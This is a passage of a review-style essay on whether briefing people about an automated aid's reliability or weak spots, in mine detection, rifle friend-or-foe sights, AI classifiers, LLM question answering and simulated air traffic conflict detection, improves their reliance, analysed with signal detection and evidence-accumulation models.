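The informed group trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did (p = 0.040), and the setting had no significant effect on trust in either group. Knocton and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced the uninformed group's trust, but their results don't support this. It is a little surprising that people who had just heard about false alarms, possibly in exaggerated numbers, trusted the aid more. Perhaps they attributed the errors to a deliberate setting, while the uninformed group could only attribute them to a poor aid.

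The two groups also differed in their criteria, where a lower number means that participants were readier to report a mine.

| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Informed | 1.12 | 1.09 |

The uninformed group became readier to report mines when the aid did, while the informed group hardly changed. The groups' responses to the setting differed significantly (p = 0.021). Knocton and colleagues think the uninformed group may have shown automation bias, since mines were no more common at the high setting. They suggest that informed users attended more to the aid's cues and overruled them when necessary.

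Disclosure did not reproduce Masalonis's 2003 result, in which briefed controllers reported more conflicts than unbriefed ones. The informed group's trust rose here, but they reported mines no more readily at the low setting and, if anything, less readily at the high one.

The difference probably comes from what each briefing implied. The controllers' briefing implied that the aid was good most of the time. The mine hunters were told how many false alarms to expect, which gave them a reason to doubt any alert. Knocton and colleagues don't report hits and false alarms separately, either overall or after each kind of output, so we can't check whether the informed group was more suspicious of alerts.

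### Rifle sights that recognise friends

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid that can be wrong in only one of its two answers. A unit on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query to a possible target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means the target is a friend. With no reply, the aid reports the target as unknown. The target could then be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

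The experiment was part of a Canadian research programme on preventing soldiers from shooting their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarised the programme when it closed. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, describes the experiment's design. Participants decided whether targets were friends or enemies without an aid, with a 67% reliable aid and with an 80% reliable aid. The experimenters told some participants the aid's positive predictive value, the probability that a signal is real when the aid indicates one.

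Bryant's colleagues were dissatisfied with how earlier researchers had often measured reliance, so they used the criterion instead. They counted firing at an enemy as a hit and firing at a friend as a false alarm. They calculated the best criterion for each condition from the proportion of enemies and the rewards and penalties in the experiment, then compared it with each participant's actual criterion to see whether the participant was relying on the aid too much or too little.

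A rough calculation shows how far the criterion should move. After a reply, the user should never fire, because this aid was always right about friends. If the two reliability figures give the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy, the odds of an enemy are about 2 to 1 with the weaker aid and 4 to 1 with the better one. For a user whose own d′ is 2, if both errors are equally bad, the best criterion after "unknown" is −0.35 with the weaker aid and −0.69 with the better one. A user who knows which aid they have should therefore fire more readily on "unknown" when the aid is better.

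The best criterion depends heavily on how bad it is to shoot a friend. If that is four times as bad as letting an enemy go, the best criterion is 0.34 with the weaker aid, so the user should lean against firing, and 0 with the better one, so the user should lean neither way. A reliability figure gives soldiers the odds but not the penalty for each mistake, and an experimenter's calculation of "appropriate" reliance uses whatever penalties the experiment set.

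Participants who did not know the aid's reliability had difficulty estimating it. According to Bryant, telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. Schuler says more cautiously that informed participants relied on the aid more appropriately than uninformed ones, so some error may have remained. In both accounts, informed participants' criteria for firing moved towards the best ones. With this aid, that can make users more or less ready to fire, depending on whether they had been underestimating or overestimating it.

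Wang and colleagues also found that participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant takes this to mean that trust acts as an intermediary between them. That is reasonable, because if belief affected reliance only through trust, and trust correlated at 0.5 with each, belief and reliance would correlate at only 0.25. But the correlations would look much the same if people partly inferred their trust from how they had been using the aid.

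In a follow-up experiment, researchers changed how users switched the aid on and what form its answer took. These changes affected trust but generally did not affect reliance, so a change in trust does not necessarily change reliance.

### Putting the reliability on the sight

A soldier may forget a percentage from a briefing, and the percentage may change during a mission. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore tested ways to show the aid's reliability on the display itself (*Beyond Identity*, 2011). Bryant describes two of the designs. One was a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and the other showed reliability as a continuous proportion. The reliability display could be part of the symbol that identified the target or separate from it.

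The degrading graphic increased sensitivity, and making the reliability display part of the identification symbol led users to rely on the aid more appropriately. Sensitivity here measures how well the user and the aid together tell friends from enemies, so information about the aid can raise it if users give the aid more weight when it is good and less when it is poor.

Showing the reliability inside the symbol probably works because users can't read one without the other. With separate displays, a busy soldier can read "unknown" and never check how reliable it is.

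Jamieson's group later studied automatic target detection, which does not depend on a transponder. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports that it helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how much to trust it. "Better" could mean more hits, fewer mistaken shots or both, so we can infer little from the article about the soldiers' criterion.

Information about the enemy can also shift a soldier's criterion, even without an aid. In another experiment in the Canadian programme, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to engage the soldiers they met. Before some blocks of trials, they read a description that mentioned a general threat. Bryant reports that they were then more likely to call a contact hostile. They did not identify real enemies significantly more often, but they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals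 for enemies, though this increase was only marginally significant.

This result is closer to what Masalonis found than anything in the aid experiments. A few lines of text about danger made people readier to report it without making them better at recognising it. Perhaps the 2003 briefing worked partly in the same way. Controllers who hear that aircraft will leave their flight plans learn something about the aid, but also that the traffic will be more hazardous, and that alone might lead them to report more conflicts. Masalonis's design can't separate these two effects, because only the briefed group heard the warning. A third group, told only that Free Flight traffic is unpredictable, could have helped separate them.

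### Which figure to give people

Knocton and colleagues gave participants a false-alarm rate, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs a positive predictive value. Schuler's review of this research suggests that the choice of statistic matters.

Users deciding whether to act on an alert need predictive values, which give the chance that the alert is true. If they are given hit and false-alarm rates instead, they have to combine them with the frequency of targets to work out that chance. At the mine detector's high setting, for example, 79% of alerts were right with mines in half of the images. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, fewer than 4% of alerts would be right. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing predictive values next.

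People are bad at this conversion when they work from probabilities. Schuler cites an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, who gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked for the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of people. They were still wrong more often than right with counts, so it is safer to do the calculation for people.

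This may explain a disappointing result from Bagheri and Jamieson's 2004 experiment on context-related reliability, which other researchers cite as a success. According to Schuler, the researchers told participants how often the automation caught faults and how often it correctly stayed silent, but performance did not improve. The uninformed participants came from an earlier study, so the comparison is not strong evidence either way, but it does weaken the case that contextual information directed people's checking in that experiment.

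Users may also give more weight to their own experience with an aid than to what they are told about it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers had people manage a simulated warehouse for two or four days with an aid that was 75% reliable. Beforehand, they gave people either the correct reliability figure or one meant to raise or lower their expectations. These statements made no difference to compliance or reliance, both of which improved with practice.

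Schuler's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants looked for threats in images with an imperfect aid while keeping a moving target centred, and they found out after each trial how they had done. Only some received figures for the aid's reliability. Both groups adjusted their behaviour as they went along, separately for when the aid gave an alert and when it stayed silent, and they accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to the tracking. Those who had the figures adjusted slightly faster.

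That is a modest benefit, and it fits the other results quite well. Where people get quick feedback, they can learn an aid's quality for themselves, so a briefing only saves them a little time. A briefing should matter more where feedback is rare. The mine hunters got no feedback during the experimental blocks, and what they were told affected them. Controllers get some feedback, but a controller who moves an aircraft because of a false alert may never find out that it was false.

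### Reliability and blind acceptance

Schuler also meta-analysed experiments in which people used an alerting aid while doing a second task. The analysis covers how people used aids of different quality, whether or not they had been told about that quality. If its regression slopes are read as changes in percentage points, when the share of alerts that were right was 10 points higher, the share that people acted on without checking was about 7 points higher. The corresponding increase for silence was about 9 points.

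A 10-point improvement in the aids was associated with about 5 points less checking after alerts and 9 points less after silence, though the difference between those two figures was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

Unquestioning acceptance therefore seems to be an ordinary response to a good aid. If a briefing convinces controllers that their aid is better in normal traffic than they had thought, they will probably check it less there, and explaining this doesn't require a special theory about briefings. However, the slopes come from comparing different aids, so they don't show whether a statement about reliability has as much effect as reliability that people experience. The warehouse experiment suggests that it may have much less.

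Schuler describes an analysis by Bliss of seven earlier studies. In it, people who knew only an alarm's overall reliability were much more likely to respond to every alarm than people who could verify each one. Responding to every alarm can be sensible for someone with no other evidence, but not for a controller with a radar display.

### Whether criteria move far enough

The mine-detection results are awkward to judge against an ideal. Take an operator whose own d′ is 2, which is roughly what the participants' 84% accuracy without the aid amounts to. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criteria are these:

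| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| After an alert | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| After silence | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| All answers together | 0.02 | −0.03 |

At the high setting, the operator should require about 0.3 more evidence before reporting a mine, whether or not the aid has given an alert. But the criterion for all the answers together falls by 0.05, because the aid gives more alerts and each one still makes a report more likely. If the operator always copied the aid, the criterion would fall by 0.49.

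The uninformed group's criterion fell by 0.11 and the informed group's by 0.03. At first glance, the informed group came closer to the ideal, and the uninformed group relied on the aid a little too much.

Knocton and colleagues print the formula for c but call the result β, though, so it is unclear which of the two these numbers measure. If the averages are values of c, a value of about 1 and an accuracy of 82% imply that participants found about 65% of the mines and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the empty images. That would be strange for people using an aid that flagged 12% or 24% of those images. Values so near 1 would make more sense as β, for which 1 is neutral. On that scale, the ideal operator's figure falls by about 0.13, and it is the uninformed group that comes closer.

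A steady criterion is also ambiguous, because an informed participant who became more sceptical of alerts would have one, and so would a participant who ignored the aid completely.

The rifle-sight experiment is better evidence, because Wang and colleagues compared people's criteria with a calculated optimum and found that disclosing the aid's reliability moved the criteria closer to it, though probably not all the way. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who also knew their aid's reliability, moved their criteria only about half as far as they should have. If controllers behave the same way, a briefing about where an aid is good will make them accept more of its judgements there, but usually still too few.

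## Explaining why or where an aid fails, from camouflage detection to AI classifiers

With a false-alarm rate, like the one Knocton and colleagues gave their mine hunters, users know how often an aid errs but not why. Knowing why affects what they conclude from each mistake they see.

### Why a soldier detector errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, describes the aid as a hypothetical "contrast detector" and gives the number of slides as 200. The instructions outlined how the detector worked and warned that it was not always accurate.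 Students rated their trust in the aid, their confidence in themselves and their reliance on the aid after the instructions and again after the last slide.

Together, the studies examined what people expect of an aid they have never used, how they react when it errs, and what changes if they know why it errs. At first the students thought the aid trustworthy and reliable. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, which summarises the experiments, adds that this early trust led people to misuse an aid that was worse than their own judgement. After seeing the aid make errors, the students distrusted even reliable aids and relied on themselves when the aid would have done better.

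Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with the student's own eliminated this disuse, even when the student never saw the aid's individual answers. Explaining why the aid might err also raised trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. An explanation can make a poor aid's errors seem as excusable as a good one's, whereas feedback favours the aid only when it is performing well.

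Dzindolet's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The review lists reliance among the things students rated, so at least some of the evidence about reliance is self-reported, as in the air traffic experiments.

### When an error stops counting against the aid

The likely mechanism is that people no longer treat an explained error as evidence that the aid is poor. Suppose a student thinks the aid is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. The student expects it to be right 75% of the time. A wrong answer is four times as likely from the poor aid, so after one error the student should lower the chance that the aid is good to 20% and expect it to be right 66% of the time. But if the student knows that a shadow on the slide would have caused either aid to make the error, the error doesn't help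 to tell them apart, and the student can reasonably go on expecting 75%.

Shadows are a recurring problem. Suppose 40% of the slides have shadows, and the aid is right on 95% of clear slides and 50% of shadowed ones. The student alone would be right on 85% of each kind.

| How the student uses the explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid altogether | 85% |
| Excuses the shadow errors and follows the aid on every slide | 77% |
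| Follows the aid on clear slides and judges shadowed ones alone | 91% |

The same explanation can make one student perform 8 percentage points worse and another 6 points better. It helps only someone who can use the reason for an error to work out when the aid is likely to fail, and who then relies on it less in those conditions.

Masalonis's briefing gave controllers such a condition, so they should have been less likely than Dzindolet's students to rely on their aid when it wasn't warranted. But the students' results support the earlier suggestion that the briefing raised acceptance partly by giving controllers a reason to excuse the aid's errors in Free Flight.

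### Marking the cases that an AI gets wrong

Developers of machine-learning systems often know where a model fails but cannot fix it, because retraining it on one kind of case can make it worse on another. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether telling users about these failures helps.

The study recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and later excluded 16. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw a short description whenever an item was of a type the AI did badly on. For reviews, the description gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review. For images, it could name two classes that the AI often confused.

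The AI was a mock-up, so the experimenters could set its errors exactly. Each participant judged 30 items, made up of 20 ordinary items and five from each of two groups on which the AI was weak. The AI was right on 19 of the ordinary items, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. For reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues told both groups of participants who had an AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of these items.

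On reviews and birds, the people with descriptions did significantly better than those working alone. They did not on satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90%. On birds, they also beat the AI's score. But they did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions, which is the comparison that would show what the descriptions added.

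The gain could have come from people catching the AI's failures or from following it more elsewhere. Catching failures clearly helped in only one of the six weak groups, which contained two similar woodpecker species. People who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the descriptions undid that harm.

The descriptions produced no such gain in the review task. If an AI is right only 20% of the time and there are two possible answers, it is best to choose the opposite of what it says. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on those where it was usually wrong would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. People with descriptions averaged about 70%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

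On the ordinary items, following the AI more often was nearly the same as being right more often, because the AI made only one mistake in 20. The midpoints of the reported confidence intervals imply that the AI's answers alone raised accuracy on ordinary reviews by about 13.5 points, while answers with descriptions raised it by about 20.5. The descriptions would then have added about 7 points, or between one and two reviews out of 20. On satellite images, they added about 1 point.

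Cabrera and colleagues call this extra reliance the more consistent of the two effects. However, the only significant differences they report on the ordinary items are between each AI group and the group working alone. The 7-point difference on reviews has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so it is suggestive at best.

Cabrera and colleagues offer an explanation close to Dzindolet's. If people can assign most of an AI's errors to a few well-defined categories, the AI looks more reliable on everything else. The review task gives this some support, because the two groups with an AI started at similar accuracy and only the group with descriptions improved significantly during the task. This would be expected if each error further reduced trust in the AI only among participants without descriptions. But the researchers looked for learning effects only after the fact, and participants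 could also have been learning how to use the descriptions.

The descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. Trust ratings would therefore not have revealed any extra acceptance, and the same was true in Masalonis's experiment.

### Teaching the rules beforehand

Cabrera's participants saw a description when they needed it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a training stage meant to teach users when to use an AI's answer and when to ignore it, which is closer to a controller's briefing.

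In an earlier experiment, Mozannar's group had asked participants to identify and describe the AI's strong and weak regions. Only half got the regions right, and that half performed significantly better. The 2023 method generates these descriptions automatically. It first maps the images or questions so that similar ones are close together. It then searches for regions where people's existing habits reduce accuracy the most, because they follow the AI when they shouldn't or ignore it when it would help. A language model describes each region, then refines the description by comparing examples inside the region with similar ones outside it.

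The search looks for people's mistakes in using the AI rather than the AI's own mistakes. If the AI is poor at something but people already ignore it there, a rule doesn't help. This was probably true of Cabrera's satellite task, because people could read the images well enough to notice the AI's errors without a description.

The training raised the accuracy of people looking for traffic lights in noisy road images by 5.2%. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI language model. Showing people the rules' recommendations during the task, without the training, made them worse at the exam questions. Because the rules cover both when to use the AI and when to ignore it, the gain on traffic lights could have come from people accepting its answers more often, accepting them less often, or choosing better when to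 accept them.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam-question training had failed. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo had weak subjects large enough to teach, and that the automatic descriptions were a more likely cause of the failure. Descriptions from Mozannar's method scored 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known weak subjects in mathematics. When Stringham and colleagues gave a newer language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions scored 4.5.

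They also questioned using joint accuracy as the measure of success. Someone can learn that the AI is poor at statistics and still be unable to answer the statistics question. A controller in Free Flight may have the same difficulty, in which case a successful briefing would look useless on a test of joint performance.

Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could predict the AI's failures. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, said for each question whether they would use the AI. They then learned about its strengths and weaknesses from Mozannar's original descriptions and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009). The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

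The average also hides some large declines.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects where predictions improved. Where predictions got worse, people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. The figures don't distinguish people who had become too trusting in these subjects from those who had become too suspicious. Similar mismatches are a risk with any briefing that people have to apply from memory. A controller who hears that an aid is weak "when aircraft leave their flight plans" may apply the warning to an aircraft that is only late, or fail to apply it to one that has turned slightly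 early.

### Following right and wrong advice

Researchers have to count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately to tell whether extra acceptance is deserved. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition on which people rely appropriately on an AI when they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act on the difference. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system may score well but doesn't meet this definition. The standard is demanding, because when a tool is much better than its user, accepting everything can be the user's most accurate policy.

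*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to the same question. Accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The method counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because people who already agreed had nothing to accept. When researchers have no record of first answers, they can estimate acceptance from a control group that worked without the AI. If 60% of the control group and 80% of the advised group chose the AI's answer, the advice raised agreement by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate is 50%.

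*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of telling people where an aid performs poorly. In the study, 272 people judged whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was a conventional statistical classifier that was right 80% of the time. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

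| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than the people without an AI. The figure for similar people came from a second program, which Behzad and colleagues had trained to find where the AI made mistakes. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that the figure was below 80% on four of them, which gave some warning, and above 80% on the other four, which was misleading.

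People who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people along with its answer followed the AI more often when it was right than people who saw only the answer. When the AI was wrong, they followed it less often if the accuracy shown was low and more often if it was high. The group that saw the AI's confidence showed the same pattern. So showing people where the AI was weak did make them accept more of its advice elsewhere, both right and wrong.

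Overall, the group that saw accuracy for similar people got about one more case right out of 40 than the group that saw only the answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain could easily be smaller in practice, because the experimenters had arranged for half of the AI's errors to carry a low accuracy figure. On its own, the second program predicted whether the first one would be right with only 66% accuracy.

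By contrast, stating the AI's overall accuracy of 80% raised the odds that people would follow its advice by 32% when it was right and by 33% when it was wrong, although the second increase was not significant by itself (estimate 0.288 on the log-odds scale, standard error 0.162). If people had been following 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, these increases would bring the rates to 88% and 67%. Sensitivity would barely change, from 0.78 to 0.76, while the criterion for accepting advice would fall from −0.64 to −0.81. The statement about overall accuracy therefore seems to have caused a bias shift towards acceptance.

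Explanations affect people who use language models in a similar way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people relied more on a model's answers, correct or incorrect, when the answers came with supporting details. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These explanations argued for an answer, whereas Dzindolet's explained why the aid might err, but both could increase unwarranted reliance. Sources and contradictions probably help because they give the user something to check.

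A designer can also have the AI give no answer where it is unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, and the results suggest only a small increase in acceptance where the AI did answer. On a subset of cases where the AI was mostly accurate, clinicians' treatment decisions were 76% accurate without the AI, 81% with an ordinary AI and 83% with one that withheld its doubtful predictions. The AI scored 91% on these cases, so the clinicians were still using it too little.

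Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a controller might make the same mistake with an aid that switches itself off when aircraft leave their flight plans.

### How much more acceptance a known weak spot justifies

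Anyone who learns that a tool is weak in one region can infer that it is better elsewhere than its overall record suggests. How much better depends on the share of its errors that fall inside the region, which Stringham and colleagues call coverage:

error rate elsewhere = overall error rate × (1 − coverage) / (1 − share of cases in the region)

Cabrera's AI was wrong on 8 of the 30 items (27%), and 7 of those errors were in the weak groups. Its error rate on the other items was 5%, so a user who learned about the weak groups had good reason to accept far more of its answers outside them. Similarly, the hypothetical conflict-detection aid described earlier is right 95% of the time in normal traffic and 65% of the time when aircraft leave their plans, so an operator who knows this has good reason to accept more of its answers in normal traffic.

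Language models can differ greatly in how many weak skills they have. Stringham and colleagues looked for weak skills in school mathematics, and counted a skill as worth teaching if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills out of 49. GPT-4o, a later and better model, had one. They excluded a further skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier, which is a little odd, since it seems the most useful one to teach. The table assumes that each skill has about the same number of problems.

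| | Share of cases in weak regions | Share of errors there | Error rate elsewhere, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera's mock AI | 33% | 88% | 0.19 |
| Hypothetical conflict-detection aid | 50% | 88% | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school mathematics | 10% | 38% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 2% | 11% | 0.91 |

A user who learns GPT-4o's one weak skill should expect only about 9% fewer errors on everything else. Almost nine in ten of its errors occur in areas the briefing does not mention. If the user treats everything outside that skill as safe, as Cabrera's participants may have done, most of the user's extra acceptance of its answers will be unjustified.

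Masalonis describes the air traffic aid as very reliable in normal traffic, so it probably resembled the first two rows more than the last two. If the controllers' extra acceptance was in normal traffic, it was probably justified. An instructor who has test data for an aid can calculate its coverage and include it in the briefing. Controllers who learn that nine in ten of the aid's mistakes happen when aircraft leave their plans have much more reason to check less the rest of the time than if the figure were one in ten.

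## Expected reliability and automated advice in simulated air traffic control

Masalonis warned controllers about weaknesses that they then saw in the traffic, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the warning and how much from what they saw. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia and Curtin University have since run experiments on simulated conflict detection that help separate the two.

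### Expecting a failure before seeing one

Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, changed what people expected of automation without changing what they experienced. Participants managed simulated air traffic with or without automation that detected and resolved conflicts. Instructions led some participants to expect the automation's reliability to stay constant and others to expect it to vary. The automation missed only one conflict, at a point when expected reliability was either high or low. Until then, the instructions were participants' only reason to doubt it.

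Participants trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and their trust also grew as they worked with it before the failure. They were better at detecting the failure when it happened at a time they expected reliability to be low. The automation reduced their workload but also made them feel less engaged, and they did not use the spare capacity to do their other tasks better.

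This is good evidence that telling people when automation is weak can affect what they catch, even before they have seen it fail. But the difference between high and low expectations could mean that the warning made people more watchful or that the reassurance made them less so. One missed conflict per person also doesn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell whether people who expected trouble searched more carefully or became more willing to call any pair a conflict, which is what Masalonis found.

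### A race between two answers

Signal detection theory describes which answer people give but not how long they take. Evidence-accumulation models describe both, so they can distinguish between explanations that predict the same hits and false alarms.

The Perth researchers use a version called the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each answer, "conflict" or "no conflict", has its own running total of evidence. When two aircraft appear, each total starts from a small random amount and grows at a steady rate, which varies from one judgement to the next. The person gives the answer whose total reaches its own threshold first. The model adds a fixed time for taking in the display and pressing the key.

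Raising both thresholds makes people slower and more accurate, because random differences in starting evidence matter less when a response requires more evidence. Lowering only the "conflict" threshold makes people more inclined to report conflicts and is the closest match to a lower decision criterion.

Advice to answer "conflict" could lower the threshold for "conflict" (the amount of evidence needed to give that answer), make evidence for "conflict" build up faster (excitation), or make evidence for "no conflict" build up more slowly (inhibition). Suppose each answer needs 100 units of evidence and two aircraft really are in conflict. Without advice, evidence for "conflict" grows by 50 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" by 35, so the person correctly answers "conflict" after 2 seconds. The table shows how long the same answer takes if advice lowers a threshold by 20 units or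 changes a rate by 10 units a second.

| Effect of the advice | Aid correctly recommends "conflict" | Aid wrongly recommends "no conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Lower threshold for the recommended answer | 1.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Faster evidence for the recommended answer | 1.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Slower evidence for the other answer | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |

Because the rates vary, the wrong answer sometimes wins the race. All three effects make the recommended answer win more often, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. In this example, only inhibition slows people when they correctly overrule the aid without speeding them up when the aid is right.

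If advice excites the recommended answer by counting directly as evidence for it, enough advice can trigger that answer before the person has taken in anything about the aircraft. This can't happen if advice only inhibits the other answer, because the recommended answer still has to reach its threshold on evidence from the display.

### Advice that holds back the other answer

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) fitted this model to the judgements of 24 people. Most were young adults, and none was described as a controller. Over two days, each person judged whether 2,400 pairs of aircraft were in conflict, with 8 seconds to decide on each pair. For half the pairs, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. Both aircraft in a pair flew at the same altitude. Conflicting aircraft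 passed within 1.5 miles of each other and safe pairs passed 8.5 to 10 miles apart, so there were no borderline cases.

The experimenters told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that accepting a wrong recommendation would cost much more than rejecting a correct one. In the bonus formula, it cost nine times as much. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned no bonus in the aided blocks.

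| | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy on matched pairs without it | Time for correct answers with the aid | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Response times followed the pattern for inhibition. The fitted model also supported inhibition, which was much larger than excitation and accounted for most of the gain from correct advice and most of the harm from wrong advice. Participants who gained more accuracy when the advice was right also tended to lose more when it was wrong (r = 0.79).

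Response times alone don't rule out every change in threshold. If advice raised the threshold for the answer it opposed, correct answers would also be slower whenever the aid was wrong. Strickland and colleagues therefore fitted another model in which the thresholds could change with each recommendation, and found no support for it.

Thresholds for both answers were slightly lower in the aided blocks on the second day, though simulations suggested that this hardly affected performance. Lower thresholds for both answers would mean that people had become less cautious in general, rather than more inclined to report conflicts in particular.

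People may use a more reliable aid differently. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in a conflict-detection task. Participants mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, as in the 2021 experiment, but accumulated evidence directly from the 95% aid's recommendations. Those who did this more also trusted the aid more. In the 2021 experiment, trust was not significantly related to how much advice helped or hurt performance.

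Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, conclude that people rely mostly on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. But their worked example supports the first claim only weakly. It reanalyses an experiment in which people detected conflicts with an aid and, in some blocks, also had to remember to respond differently to certain call signs. The evidence for inhibition was strong in the blocks with this memory task. In the blocks without it, one test favoured inhibition (p < 0.01), but a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was almost exactly 1, favouring neither. Thresholds were again lower with the aid than without it.

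### A bias shift without a lower threshold

The 2021 results show how a criterion can appear to move when thresholds barely do. Participants were about equally accurate on conflicts and safe pairs, so the averages imply that after a "conflict" recommendation they reported about 94% of real conflicts and 27% of safe pairs as conflicts. The standard formula then gives c = −0.47, compared with 0.47 after a "no conflict" recommendation. According to the accumulation model, participants required about the same amount of evidence whatever the aid recommended, but evidence for the answer it had not recommended built up more slowly. The answers alone would suggest instead that participants required less evidence for the recommended answer.

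The bias shift in 2003 could have arisen in the same way, even if the briefed controllers needed no less evidence to report a conflict. Response times could have helped identify the cause. If the briefing lowered the threshold for "conflict", controllers should have reported conflicts faster with or without an alert. If it made alerts suppress the answer "safe" more strongly, they should have taken longer to reject false alerts but accepted true ones no faster. If they counted the alert as evidence, they should have accepted alerts faster.

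The last possibility is the closest to unquestioning acceptance, because the controller could decide from the alert before examining the aircraft. The comparison of 75% and 95% reliable aids makes this realistic. If the briefing persuaded controllers that the aid outperformed them in normal traffic, they may have gone from using it to check their own judgement to relying on it in place of that judgement. It is uncertain whether a briefing alone can cause that change, because the evidence comes from aids that actually differed in reliability.

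The 2021 averages are also relevant to the sluggish adjustment that Bartlett and McCarley found with coloured dots. A person who is right 89% of the time without help and wants the most correct answers should move the criterion by about 0.90 in response to a 90% reliable aid. The 2021 participants moved it about half as far. But under the actual bonus formula, the best shift was only about 0.24, so they followed the aid more than they should have to maximize their pay. They didn't know the exact penalties, and might have done better if they had.

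The task leaves out finding the pair of aircraft to judge, which is a large part of a controller's job. Strickland and colleagues expect that an aid that reliably directs attention to the right part of the display will speed up people's answers. In a real sector, an alert might therefore save time by shortening the search, even if it works by inhibition once the controller has found the aircraft.

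### Learning reliability from experience

After a briefing, people keep learning from what the tool does. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships with an aid whose reliability changed without notice. For each ship, the students made their own choice, rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be right.

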